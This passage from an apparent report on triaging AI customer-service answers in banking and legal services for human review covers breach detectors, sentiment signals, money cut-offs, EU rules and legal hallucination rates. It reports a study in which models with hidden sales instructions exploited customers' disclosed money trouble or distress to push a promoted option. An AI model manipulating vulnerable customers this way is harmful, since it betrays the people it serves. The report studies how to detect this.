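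The test set also shows why a bank should check both sides of the conversation. In 45% of the pairs, the customer sought a breach of the rules but the assistant's response followed them. A bank may want to look into a customer who asks how to avoid money-laundering checks, but a refusal to help needs no correction. In another 2.9% of pairs, a lawful query led to a non-compliant response. These make up about one in eleven of the non-compliant responses, and a detector that read only customers' messages would miss them all.

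Performance can drop sharply when the rules change. Dou and colleagues collected ten policy documents from sources outside the training data, and experts wrote 100 queries that would violate them. FinGuard's F1 score was 68.4% before further training on the documents and 93.6% afterwards. Because all 100 queries were violations, these scores mean that FinGuard caught 52% of them before the training and 88% after it. The test contained no lawful queries, so it couldn't measure how many extra false alarms the training caused. A British or American bank would face a bigger change, since the data is in Chinese and reflects only Chinese rules.

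### Replies that exploit a customer's difficulties

An assistant can also use what customers reveal about themselves to sell them something. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an airline customer must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund, and says money is extremely tight. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With hidden instructions from the airline to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

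The researchers repeated this kind of test with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions, some about finance, insurance and law. They recorded which of two options each model preferred, then told it to promote the other. Each customer message disclosed anxiety, money trouble, poor understanding of the subject or having nobody to ask. A matched control message stated the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the disclosure to push the promoted option, hurry the decision or discourage the customer from asking others.

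Fourteen of the 15 models followed the sales instruction, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to support the sale. The nine open models pushed the chosen option in 14% of replies without an instruction and in 54% with an open instruction. GPT-6.1-sol almost never complied. A bank can therefore avoid much of this harm by choosing a model that rarely follows such instructions and by keeping sales targets out of the assistant's instructions, which is more reliable than catching every bad reply afterwards.

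Detection was weakest where customers most needed it. The best detector read the customer's message and the assistant's sales reply and decided whether the reply was exploitative. The table shows the share of the open models' exploitative replies that it missed.

| What the customer disclosed | Vulnerable customer | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| Money trouble | 28.6% | 10.4% |
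| Poor understanding | 28.5% | 15.7% |
| Nobody to ask | 15.0% | 8.1% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and exploitative replies share most of their words. Both may include "I understand that money is tight", but they differ in what follows. A control customer gives the assistant less to sympathise with, so a mention of their circumstances is more likely to be part of a sales pitch. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

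Even the recommendation can be worded almost identically whether or not it helps the customer. "Since money is tight, take the refund" helps the airline customer, but "take the voucher" in the same sentence does not. The detector had no information about which option the company was promoting, because the study assumed an outside auditor would be using it. A bank has this information and could give it to its detector. That should help, but the study did not test it.

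The miss rates also apply only if an earlier step has already found the sales replies. A more realistic test had detectors search for exploitative replies among all the replies the open models gave with an open sales instruction or with none. About 9% of these replies were exploitative. The best detector had 67% recall and 65% precision, so in 10,000 replies it would catch about 610 of the 910 exploitative ones, miss 300 and raise 320 false alarms. A bank whose assistant has no sales target should see far fewer exploitative replies, which would lower the detector's precision.

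Jiang and colleagues recommend a lower threshold, or human review, for replies to customers who disclose distress or money trouble. Lowering the threshold would catch more bad replies, but it would also cause more false alarms than the same change would for other customers, because the detector is worse at telling good replies from bad ones in these conversations. On replies about money, its AUROC was 0.81 for vulnerable customers and 0.94 for the controls.

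People also find the distinction difficult. Two annotators read 300 replies and agreed closely on which ones pushed an option (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less on which were exploitative (0.69). The detector was tested only on replies that two language models had labelled the same way, so the test left out many borderline cases that a bank's reviewers would have to settle.

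### Recognising vulnerability in the customer's own words

A lower threshold for vulnerable customers works only if the bank knows who they are, and the bank must respond to signs of vulnerability even when customers do not call themselves vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether vulnerability can be detected when customers don't state their difficulties, because their customers disclosed each one in a scripted sentence. Li and colleagues included a setting with a vulnerable customer who had debts and limited financial knowledge, but they measured only whether the judge found advice.

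Two of the results suggest that a detector could do worse on messages unlike those it was trained on. When Jiang and colleagues reworded the disclosures in ways that were not in the training data, the detector's AUROC for exploitation fell from 0.88 to 0.82. When they trained it on three of the four difficulties and tested it on the fourth, the AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained on all four. A bank that trained a detector on messages about debt should not assume that it would work on messages about bereavement.

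The NatWest assistant checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable, but the bank tested its handoff component on trigger phrases. Customers are often less explicit. A widower may ask how to remove a name from a joint account without mentioning a death, and someone with memory problems may ask the same question again an hour later. The customer with the £420 payment says they can't cover the rent. A language model should be able to recognise this as money trouble, even though the message contains no obvious keywords such as "debt" or "hardship".

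A bank could test its detector on customers who later told a member of staff about an illness, a bereavement or a debt. Specialists would read those customers' earlier chats, mark the ones that already contained a sign of the problem, and count how many of these the detector had flagged. This would find cases much faster than reading random conversations. But it would overstate recall if customers who eventually tell someone also give clearer hints beforehand, so the bank would still need to check some random conversations.

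The threshold should also depend on what the bank does after a flag. Adding a sentence about help with bills does little harm if the customer does not need it, so weak evidence is enough. Passing the customer to a specialist team takes up staff time and may feel intrusive, so it should require stronger evidence or a direct request. If the bank used the same threshold for both, it would offer help too rarely or refer customers too often.

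### Triggers based on the amount of money

An amount of money is easier to identify than advice or vulnerability because the bank's own records contain it. Rearranging the earlier break-even rule gives a cut-off in pounds. If a review costs £4 and catches 80% of harmful errors, the cut-off is £5 divided by the chance of a harmful error.

| Chance that the answer contains a harmful error | Review when the possible loss exceeds |
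|---|---|
| 0.5% | £1,000 |
| 1% | £500 |
| 2% | £250 |
| 5% | £100 |

The cut-off is therefore only as good as the bank's estimate of its error rate.

The customer's balance matters because losing the same amount can harm some customers more than others. A customer with £20,000 in the account would lose only the £420 itself, but one who needed it for rent might also pay £150 in late fees and borrowing costs. At a 1% error rate, the total of £570 would exceed the £500 cut-off, while £420 alone would not.

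It makes more sense to trigger a review when the estimated total loss passes a single cut-off than to rely on the payment's percentage of the balance. The estimate should include knock-on costs, judged from the balance and any bills due soon. A percentage alone could flag a £3 payment from a £4 balance because it is 75% of the customer's money, even though a review would cost more than the payment. It could also miss a £5,000 payment from a £200,000 balance, which is well worth checking but is only 2.5% of the balance.

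Customers and criminals can also stay below a cut-off by splitting a payment. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up deposits is a familiar way to avoid these reports. Dou and colleagues use a request for help with this as their example of prohibited information. A bank should therefore add up related payments over several days. Otherwise, a scammer could persuade a customer to send £240 five times without triggering a £250 cut-off.

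None of the three teams that tested classifiers on advice, breaches or exploitation measured the effect of the amount of money involved, so their results do not show where a bank should set the cut-off. Mills expects stronger controls for high-value actions but gives no figure. Reporting limits such as the $10,000 rule do not help set the cut-off either, because they exist to help investigators trace money, and a much smaller loss can leave a customer unable to pay the rent. Banks also have reason to keep their cut-offs private, since a fraudster who knew the figure would stay just below it.

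A bank can still test possible cut-offs on its own records. It can count how many conversations each cut-off would have flagged last month without labelling any of them, then use random checks to estimate the error rate for small, medium and large amounts. If a £250 cut-off would fill the review queue and a £500 one would leave half of it empty, the bank can choose a figure in between and use the error rates to estimate what the unreviewed conversations are likely to cost. The cut-off should not apply to reports of unauthorised payments, because the bank has to act on those however small the amount.

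## What sentiment shifts, repetition and growing complexity predict

A bank can read the amount at stake from a single message, but other signals appear only over the course of a conversation, such as when the customer becomes irritated, rephrases a question, or raises a second problem before the assistant has solved the first. Companies have long used these signals to find unhappy customers. Whether they also help a bank find harmful answers depends on how often those answers make customers unhappy during the chat.

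### Measuring a change in tone

A program measures a sentiment shift by scoring each customer message and comparing the scores. Wang and colleagues used a language model to score messages from Alibaba's customers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative). In one example chat, a customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of only 598. The AI agent replied that there was no problem with the refund. A worker later found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. The customer's first five messages, all sent before the worker explained this, scored 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2.

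| Measure of the shift | Result for these five messages |
|---|---|
| Change from the previous message to the latest | 0 |
| Slope of the best-fitting straight line | +0.2 per message |
| Highest score minus the average | 0.4 |

All three figures are small for a five-point scale, although the customer was missing money and had received a wrong answer. "Where is my money?" scored only 2. A threshold low enough to flag this chat would flag almost any customer who showed mild impatience.

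Scores also tend to be less certain when the tone changes. *When to Call an LLM* (2026) describes a system in which a small emotion classifier sends messages it is unsure about to a larger model. Across three datasets, it sent messages that followed an emotional shift 1.11 to 1.17 times as often as messages in general. The effect is modest, but accuracy on these messages matters most for detecting shifts.

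### Measuring repetition and complexity

A program can detect rephrasing by converting each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how similar two lists are. In *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents*, Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues (2017) counted two customer messages as a rephrasing if their similarity was at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. They excluded messages that expressed positive emotion, because a customer who thanks the assistant twice is not repeating a question. They applied the same test to the assistant's replies, because an assistant that keeps repeating an answer has probably misunderstood the customer.

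The simplest measure of complexity is the number of turns. A program can also count separate requests, or track when the customer's purpose changes, as one of Alibaba's monitoring algorithms does. Requests for an exception to policy, such as waiving a fee or accepting a late claim, are harder to count because the program has to compare each request with the policy. None of the log studies described below counted requests for exceptions.

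Some systems discard part of this information. The one in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, for example, resets its counts when the subject changes. A bank that copied this design should keep a separate count of topics, because otherwise a customer with four connected problems would look like four customers with one simple problem each.

### Early studies of real conversations

Sandbank's team at IBM worked with logs from two companies' chatbots. Four experts in chatbot design each read the same 1,100 conversations with the first chatbot, a sales assistant, and marked those so bad that they would want a person to step in. The team counted a conversation as "egregious" if at least three experts marked it, and 95 conversations met that standard.

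The researchers compared three detectors. The first looked for requests for a human and for replies in which the chatbot said it had no training on the subject. The second was trained on the text of the conversation. The third, which the researchers developed, used behavioural cues such as rephrasing, peaks of negative emotion, repeated replies and length. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

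| Detector | Caught, of 95 | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 51 | about 130 | 0.37 |
| Text | 53 | about 60 | 0.50 |
| Behavioural cues | 75 | about 85 | 0.59 |

Behavioural cues raised F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by nine points, which is the relative improvement of around 20% claimed in the paper. The gain came from recall, which rose from 56% to 79%, while precision hardly changed (46% to 47%).

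Behavioural cues also transferred better to the second company, which gave technical support for software. In 200 of its conversations, the detector that used these cues caught 13 of the 16 egregious ones without retraining, while the text detector caught one. The sample is tiny, but the difference makes sense because customers of a software firm and an online shop use different words but repeat themselves in similar ways.

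Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, tried to predict when a chatbot should hand a chat over to a person. Experts labelled every message in 7,500 Taobao sales chats about clothing and make-up, marking about 19% as points for a handoff. The resulting model had an F1 of 67% on clothing and 69% on make-up, about five to seven points above the best earlier method. The researchers then tested the model with one component removed at a time.

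| Component removed | Fall in F1, clothing | Fall in F1, make-up |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion score | 1.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Matching of repeated or irrelevant messages | 3.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Difficulty, based on length, rare words and parts of speech | 1.9 points | 4.9 points |

Emotion added the least on both datasets. However, the experts were instructed to mark unsatisfactory answers, negative emotion and requests for a person, and were allowed to mark repeated messages too. The model's success with repetition therefore partly reflects how the experts defined the target.

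Under F1, a handoff one message early counts as a complete miss, so Liu and colleagues devised a score that gives partial credit. A flag d messages away from the nearest correct handoff point scores exp(−d²/2T²), where T is the chosen tolerance. A flag one message early scores 0.61 when T is 1 and 0.95 when T is 3. An optional setting penalises late flags more than early ones.

The score averages over the flags the model raises, not over the points where a handoff was due. In a chat with three such points, a model that missed the first two and flagged the third would get a perfect score. A bank should therefore also measure how long the customer waited after the first point.

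Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, trained one model to predict both the handoff points and the customer's final rating. They used 13,540 Taobao chats, each rated unsatisfied, met or well satisfied. F1 for handoffs was 69% on clothing and 66% on make-up. Both scores fell by about four points when the two tasks could not exchange information.

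In the same study, the last message predicted the rating much better than the general tone of the chat. On the make-up chats, where the three classes were equally common, a version that used only the last message was right 77% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that took a majority vote across all the customer's messages and 81% for the full model. This helps a firm that checks conversations afterwards, but it is little use for handing a chat to a person, because by the last message the customer is about to leave.

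Insurance calls provide the closest early evidence from finance. *Prediction of User Request and Complaint in Spoken Customer-Agent Conversations* (Lackovic, Montacié and colleagues, 2022) introduced HealthCall, a set of 2,416 recorded calls to the French health insurer Malakoff Humanis. The staff who took the calls tagged 38% of them as complaints, but their tagging is a different test from the legal definition of a complaint.

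A classifier using the transcripts reached an unweighted average recall of 70.3%. This measure averages the recall for complaints and the recall for other calls, so guessing scores 50%. If the two recalls were equal, the F1 for complaints would be about 64%. With those same recalls, if complaints made up only 2% of calls, about one flag in 22 would be a real complaint. The researchers tuned the classifier on the same calls they used to report the score, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

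The classifier could process only 512 tokens at a time, while some calls ran to more than 5,000 words. The last 512 tokens of the transcript were more useful than the first 512 for complaints (68.0% against 66.4%). The opening was more useful for telling apart questions about reimbursement and membership. A bank could likewise identify the subject from the start of a conversation and look for dissatisfaction towards the end.

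### Newer studies with language models

Current language models can estimate how satisfied a customer is from a whole conversation. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, used GPT-5.4 to label 70,450 support chats from an online fundraising platform, with one prompt for the customer's tone and another for their likely rating from 1 to 5. Customers had rated 3,911 of the chats, and 355 of those ratings were low (3 or less).

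| Signal | Low ratings caught, of 355 | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | about 107 | about 260 | 0.29 |
| Low predicted satisfaction | about 110 | about 105 | 0.39 |

Asking about satisfaction instead of tone removed more than half of the false alarms but found almost no more of the unhappy customers, and each method missed about 70% of them. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, which has an interest in the comparison because its product did the labelling. That interest is unlikely to explain the low recall, which counts against both methods.

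*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between GPT-4.1's estimates and customers' ratings, compared with 0.47 in Potteiger's study. GPT-4.1 is an older model, so the difference may come from the customers or the type of service. GPT-4.1 also scored the agent's handling, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort separately. The outcome score should interest a bank most, because a polite assistant can leave a problem unsolved.

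Ratings describe whole chats, so they do not show which reply disappointed the customer. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the individual replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify those replies from the user's next message. Of the 824 messages, 17.8% followed an unsatisfactory reply.

Saito and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when given only the user's message and 19.9% when also given the reply the user was reacting to. In one case it apparently misclassified an ordinary change of topic as annoyance.

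Comparing each message with the user's previous one helped some methods. One program that looks for unusual messages improved from 20.0% to 32.8%. It did better on short messages whose style had changed sharply, such as one user's reply of just "SHORTER" to a draft for an Instagram page. But a small trained classifier scored 33.1% from the latest message alone and gained almost nothing from the earlier one. A change in style is therefore a weak signal, and a good classifier may already pick up much of it.

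### What the labels measure

The IBM experts judged whether a conversation had gone badly, and the Taobao experts judged whether the customer needed a person. Ratings record how customers felt about a chat or a reply, and the HealthCall tags record what staff thought the caller was doing. None of the labels in these studies came from checking the answers against account records, policies or the law. A high score therefore shows that a detector can find visible trouble, but not that sentiment finds costly errors.

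Satisfaction can fall without an error, as the Alibaba experiment shows. Customers rated chats that the AI agent finished alone 0.86 points lower than matched chats with human workers, but they were no more likely to return about the same issue within seven days. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated. Ratings also fell where workers took over on their own initiative. Repeat contacts in those chats fell by 3.2 percentage points, but the evidence for that drop is weak.

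Ratings are also voluntary, and customers rated only 17% of Alibaba's chats and about 6% of those in each of the two newer satisfaction studies. If calm customers with unsolved problems rate less often than angry ones, a detector trained on ratings will learn little about the calm ones.

Suppose a customer writes, "I've been on hold all morning and your app is a joke. What time does the Leeds branch close on Saturday?" The assistant gives the right time. A sentiment detector will probably flag the chat, and the bank will pay £4 for a reviewer to confirm a correct answer. The bank may still want to apologise for the phone queue.

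The £420 conversation has the opposite problem, because it is only one calm message and one reply. There is no earlier message to compare it with and no rephrased question to detect. The only measure of complexity that might flag it is a count of separate problems, since the customer mentions both an unknown payment and the rent. Neither study would have included a chat this short, since the IBM researchers removed conversations of fewer than two turns and Potteiger required at least three messages.

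A longer chat would not necessarily reveal the problem. One of Potteiger's customers reported that the platform had taken a donation twice and had not sent a refund. The model recorded a neutral tone and predicted a satisfaction score of 4, but the customer gave the chat a 1. The tone was neutral or positive in 75% of the chats in which the model found a concrete problem. Flagging every chat with such a problem would not narrow the review much, because the model found one in 76% of all chats.

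A bank can measure how often angry customers get wrong answers by recording the sentiment score of each conversation it checks at random. It already needs these checks to estimate its error rate. Suppose 2% of all answers contain a harmful error, compared with 3% of answers to angry customers. If a review costs £4 and catches 80% of errors, the potential loss at which it breaks even would be £250 for answers overall and about £167 for answers to angry customers. That would justify a slightly lower cut-off for money at stake when a customer is angry, but not a review of every answer to an angry customer.

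### Errors across dialects, languages and subjects

Sentiment scores are less accurate for some groups of customers. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared emotion detectors on tweets in African American Vernacular English and in General American English. African American annotators fluent in the dialect supplied all the correct labels for tweets with many of its features. Models based on GPT and on BERT, an older type of language model, wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in the dialect as in General American English.

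Profanity seems to explain part of the difference. The models' predictions and the labels of annotators from outside the community depended more on profanity than fluent speakers' labels did. Predicted anger also rose with the share of African American residents in a neighbourhood (a correlation of 0.27). A bank that used such a detector could treat some areas as angrier than others because of how people there write.

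The problem may not be limited to emotion detectors or to American models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested which adjectives ten language models from several parts of the world associated with speakers of different dialects. When the speaker was a possible roommate, all ten models had elevated negative associations with African American Vernacular English. This result makes it less likely that a bank could avoid the bias just by choosing another supplier, although the study did not test sentiment scoring.

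Scoring the change in tone between messages could remove part of the error. If a detector adds the same amount b to the score of every message in a dialect, the difference between two messages with unbiased scores s₁ and s₂ is (s₂ + b) − (s₁ + b) = s₂ − s₁, so the bias cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the detector reacts to particular words, because a customer who swears in a friendly way in one message and not in the next would still appear to change mood.

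There is less evidence on how detectors perform across languages. The Taobao studies used Chinese, HealthCall used French and the tests by Saito and colleagues used English, but each used different labels, so their scores do not show whether detectors work better in one language than another. Bian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition*, built a Chinese dataset with labels for satisfaction, emotion and changes of emotion, partly because few such datasets existed. Customers in some cultures may express dissatisfaction more indirectly, which would cause detectors to miss it rather than raise false alarms. A bank with customers in several languages would have to compare the detector's scores with speakers' own judgements in each language.

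Financial vocabulary also causes errors. Potteiger cites a 2011 study by Loughran and McDonald, who found that about three-quarters of the words a standard dictionary counted as negative were not negative in financial text. "Liability" is one example. Modern language models make this mistake less often, but a bank that still uses a word list could flag a customer for asking about ordinary products.

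### Voice and text under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates emotion recognition only when a system infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. This includes voice but not typed words. Typing rhythm can also count, so a chat system that judged stress from a customer's typing speed would need a separate legal check.

| What the bank analyses | Treatment under the Act | Applies from |
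|---|---|---|
| The words in a customer's chat | Outside the emotion recognition rules | – |
| Emotion in a customer's voice | The bank must inform the customer | 2 August 2026 |
| Emotion in a customer's voice | Duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Emotion in an employee's voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July. Data protection law applies to chat logs, even though the emotion recognition rules do not.

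Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not cover tracking customers' anger. A bank that records both sides of a call on one channel should therefore separate them before analysing emotion. A program that reads only the transcript probably falls outside the ban, because it uses the words and not the sound of the voice.

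The HealthCall results suggest that a bank might lose little by using transcripts instead of audio. On complaints, the best audio classifier scored 59.9% and text scored 70.3%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to audio, because the text model was French while the audio model had learned from English recordings. Six measures of pauses and turn-taking scored 57.0%, not far below the audio classifier. The most informative of these was the share of the call in which the customer paused and then continued speaking.

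### Using sentiment to order the queue

Sentiment is better suited to deciding which customers to help first than which answers need checking. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) studied disputes between buyers and sellers. Emotion labels from language models explained, in some cases, about 35% of the variation in how people felt about the outcome, without any information on what the dispute was about. Emotion is therefore useful to a bank that wants to prevent bad experiences. The Alibaba results also support reaching frustrated customers early.

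A bank deciding which case to review first needs to know how quickly each expected loss grows while the customer waits. For example, two cases might each take five minutes to review. In one, a calm customer has reported a stolen card, and the expected loss grows by £3 a minute. In the other, an angry customer may close their account, and the expected loss grows by £1 a minute. Reviewing the angry customer's case first adds £15 to the expected loss while the fraud case waits, compared with £5 if the bank reviews the fraud case first.

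Anger can raise the estimated harm from waiting, but it should not replace the rest of the estimate. If the bank sorted by tone alone, the customer who asked about the Leeds branch would go ahead of the one with the £420 payment. Among customers facing similar losses and deadlines, the bank can reasonably start with the one whose tone is getting worse. Even then, a detector that misreads a dialect would move some people ahead of others for no good reason, so the bank should compare waiting times between groups.

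When frustration is the only signal, the assistant can offer to transfer the customer to a person instead of sending the conversation for review. The customer can correct a false alarm by declining, and a declined offer takes almost no time. The offer may also keep the worker from seeing a discouraging label. Wang and colleagues think that Alibaba's workers put less effort into chats flagged by the frustration alarm because those chats already seemed beyond repair, but they did not test whether the alarm itself discouraged the workers. A bank could test that by hiding the reason for the handoff from half of its staff.

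## Signals for legal questions

For a legal question, the time left before a deadline is a better guide to whom to help first than the customer's tone, though tone may help a bank decide. A tenant who politely asks a chatbot how to answer an eviction notice can lose their home because a form reached the court a day late.

AI systems answer legal questions in three main settings. Clients of a law firm ask about their own cases, and a lawyer is responsible for the answers they get. Customers of a legal-service company may get documents and guidance with no lawyer involved. Courts and legal-aid charities run assistants for people who have no lawyer. In the last setting, referring a question to a person may mean sending the user to a helpline with a queue of several days, and that delay can do harm.

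### Legal information, legal advice and unauthorised practice

Legal information describes the law or a procedure in general terms, while legal advice applies the law to one person's facts to tell them where they stand or what to do. "A tenant who receives a summons must file an answer by the deadline" is information, and "File an answer and argue that the landlord never fixed the heating" is advice. The sentence the tenant most needs, "You received the summons on 3 October, so your answer is due on 13 October," is harder to classify, because someone has to pick the right rule for this tenant's case before calculating the date.

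US states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, with some exceptions, and anyone else who does so commits the unauthorised practice of law. Definitions vary, but they usually cover advising a person on their own legal problem, drafting legal documents for them and representing them in court. England and Wales require authorisation only for listed activities, such as conducting litigation. Anyone may give general legal advice there, although immigration advice has its own rules.

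The line between legal information and legal advice affects where a flagged question should go. If a court's chatbot refers a tenant's request for advice to a court clerk, the tenant is no better off, because American court clerks may not give legal advice either. The request needs to go to a lawyer or another adviser legally allowed to answer it.

### What Opinion 512 asks of lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion applies lawyers' existing duties to their use of the technology. Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* lists these duties as competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts, bringing only claims with merit, supervising others and setting fees. ABA opinions are not binding, but most states base their rules for lawyers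 on the ABA's model.

A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence, according to a guide from the legal-AI vendor Vaquill. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, they need not read every contract in the large set.

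That allows triage, but only within the kind of work the lawyer has tested. Checking an assistant's answers about parking fines doesn't show whether its answers about child custody are reliable. The opinion doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so each firm has to choose its own and be ready to defend it.

Vaquill adds that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter. A firm has to settle this before the first question arrives, because a reviewer cannot remove the information later.

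### Laws, bills and a lawsuit in 2026

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). New York's Senate Bill 7263 would affect legal chatbots most. It would bar a chatbot from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that state law lets only a licensed professional give. People could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the breach was wilful. The duty would fall on whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not on a developer that only licenses the technology to them (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability For Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*).

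Operators would have to tell users that they were talking to an AI system, but the notice would not protect operators from liability. What counts as "substantive" is unclear, and litigants are expected to fight over it, according to Mondaq's *New York Moves To Curb "AI Impersonation" Of Licensed Professionals*. A legal-service company might respond by sending every question about a customer's own case to a lawyer, or by refusing to answer. Refusing would be cheaper but would leave people who can't afford a lawyer with less help than they have now.

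The bill had reached the Senate floor by March, but neither chamber had passed it as of early May, according to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026). Virginia legislators set aside a similar bill, and New Hampshire's version would not let users sue. Consumer law already limits what companies may claim. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order that stops DoNotPay from advertising its AI service as equal to a human lawyer unless it has evidence.

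California's legislature unanimously passed a bill on how attorneys and arbitrators use generative AI, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Calif. Bill Regulating Atty AI Use Heads To Newsom's Desk*. The governor signed limits on AI in legal practice on 30 September, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*.

Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in March 2026, may test whether a chatbot can practise law. The insurer had settled a disability claim in January 2024 on terms that barred the claimant from bringing it again. According to Nippon, she later uploaded an email from her lawyer to ChatGPT, which endorsed her doubts about the lawyer's advice. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer* reports that she then dismissed the lawyer and tried to reopen the case. According to the complaint, as described in ABA Journal's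 *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she later filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help.

Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages from OpenAI, which told reporters that the complaint had no merit. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, the central question is whether OpenAI practised law by suggesting a strategy and drafting court documents. If Nippon's account is right, the conversation contained two strong reasons for a referral before anyone filed anything: a confidential email from a lawyer and a decision about whether to follow that lawyer's advice.

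### The signals and the harm behind each

In the table, "served" means that someone has formally delivered court papers to a person, which usually starts a deadline.

| Signal | What a user might write | Harm behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A running deadline | "I have until Friday to appeal" | The person loses the right to respond, however good their case |
| Papers already served | "A man handed me a summons" | The court can decide the case without hearing from them |
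| Uncertain jurisdiction | "My landlord lives in another state" | A correct answer about the wrong place's law |
| Home, liberty, immigration status or custody at risk | "They want to take my kids" | A loss that money cannot repair |
| A choice between courses of action | "Should I settle or go to trial?" | An irreversible decision based on part of the facts |
| Confidential facts | "Here is my lawyer's email" | The other side may be able to obtain them |
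| A citation that does not resolve | A case number with no match | The person relies on law that does not exist, and a court may penalise them |

Deadlines, served papers and the four serious risks suit fixed rules that send the question to a person. When the jurisdiction is unclear, the assistant can usually ask where the user lives before involving a person. The best way to protect confidential facts is to warn users before their first message, since a referral shows those facts to one more reader. At a law firm, this could create a conflict of interest if the firm already acts for the other side, so the firm should check the parties' names before a lawyer opens the conversation.

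### How often legal answers are wrong

The best-known test, in *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025), is now mostly of historical interest. It found that commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although the suppliers had advertised them as avoiding or eliminating such errors.

In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The products struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, which supports treating jurisdiction as a signal. Lawyers make mistakes too. Alexi, the company behind one of the products, says in a press release that its product scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI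 Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products, including ChatGPT, scored within four points of each other. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the companies that dominate the market did not take part.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results. It tested eight systems that look up legal texts before answering, built from two search methods and four language models. The systems answered 317 questions, about half in English on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and half in French on a national civil code. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and counted the answer as flawed if the evidence contradicted or failed to support at least one claim.

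Between 8% and 48% of answers were flawed, depending on the system and the body of law. The 8% figure, for a GPT-5 system's answers on the civil code, is probably too low. The same results show that 16.6% of those answers contained a contradicted claim, and every such answer should also count as flawed. The inconsistency may arise because the two measures compare answers with different texts. Across all systems and bodies of law, between 5% and 28% of answers contained a contradicted claim.

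Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. On GDPR questions, the same GPT-5 system made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but 20% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Half of those answers had only one, so a reviewer would save time if the system highlighted the doubtful sentence instead of flagging the whole reply.

A false premise in the question seems worth adding to the list of signals. A third-party legal expert wrote 142 further questions, some of which assumed a rule that does not exist. On the GDPR questions, all six systems in this second test gave flawed answers more often when the question had a false premise than when it asked for general research, though only 26 GDPR questions had a false premise. The GPT-5 system with keyword search gave flawed answers to 31% of the false-premise questions and 16% of the general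 research questions. A tenant might make the same kind of mistake by asking how many days after the notice the landlord can change the locks, when the landlord may have no right to change them without a court order.

Das and colleagues also report that questions in the style of legal experts generally led to fewer errors than those in the style of officials or citizens, but this holds only for some weaker systems. On the civil code, a system built on Llama 3 gave flawed answers to 26% of expert-style questions and 80% of citizen-style questions. The pattern reversed for the GPT-5 system with the same search method, where the rates were 12% and 3%. The citizen-style questions also had no missing facts or irrelevant detail.

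Even at the lower error rates, many answers are worth reviewing. Suppose a lawyer's review costs £40 and catches 80% of harmful errors. If 8% of answers are flawed and a quarter of those would do harm, then 2% of answers are harmful, and under the break-even rule a lawyer should review any answer with more than £2,500 at stake. The stakes are far higher than that when a customer could lose their home or a custody case, and far lower when they ask about court opening hours.

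### What a citation check catches and misses

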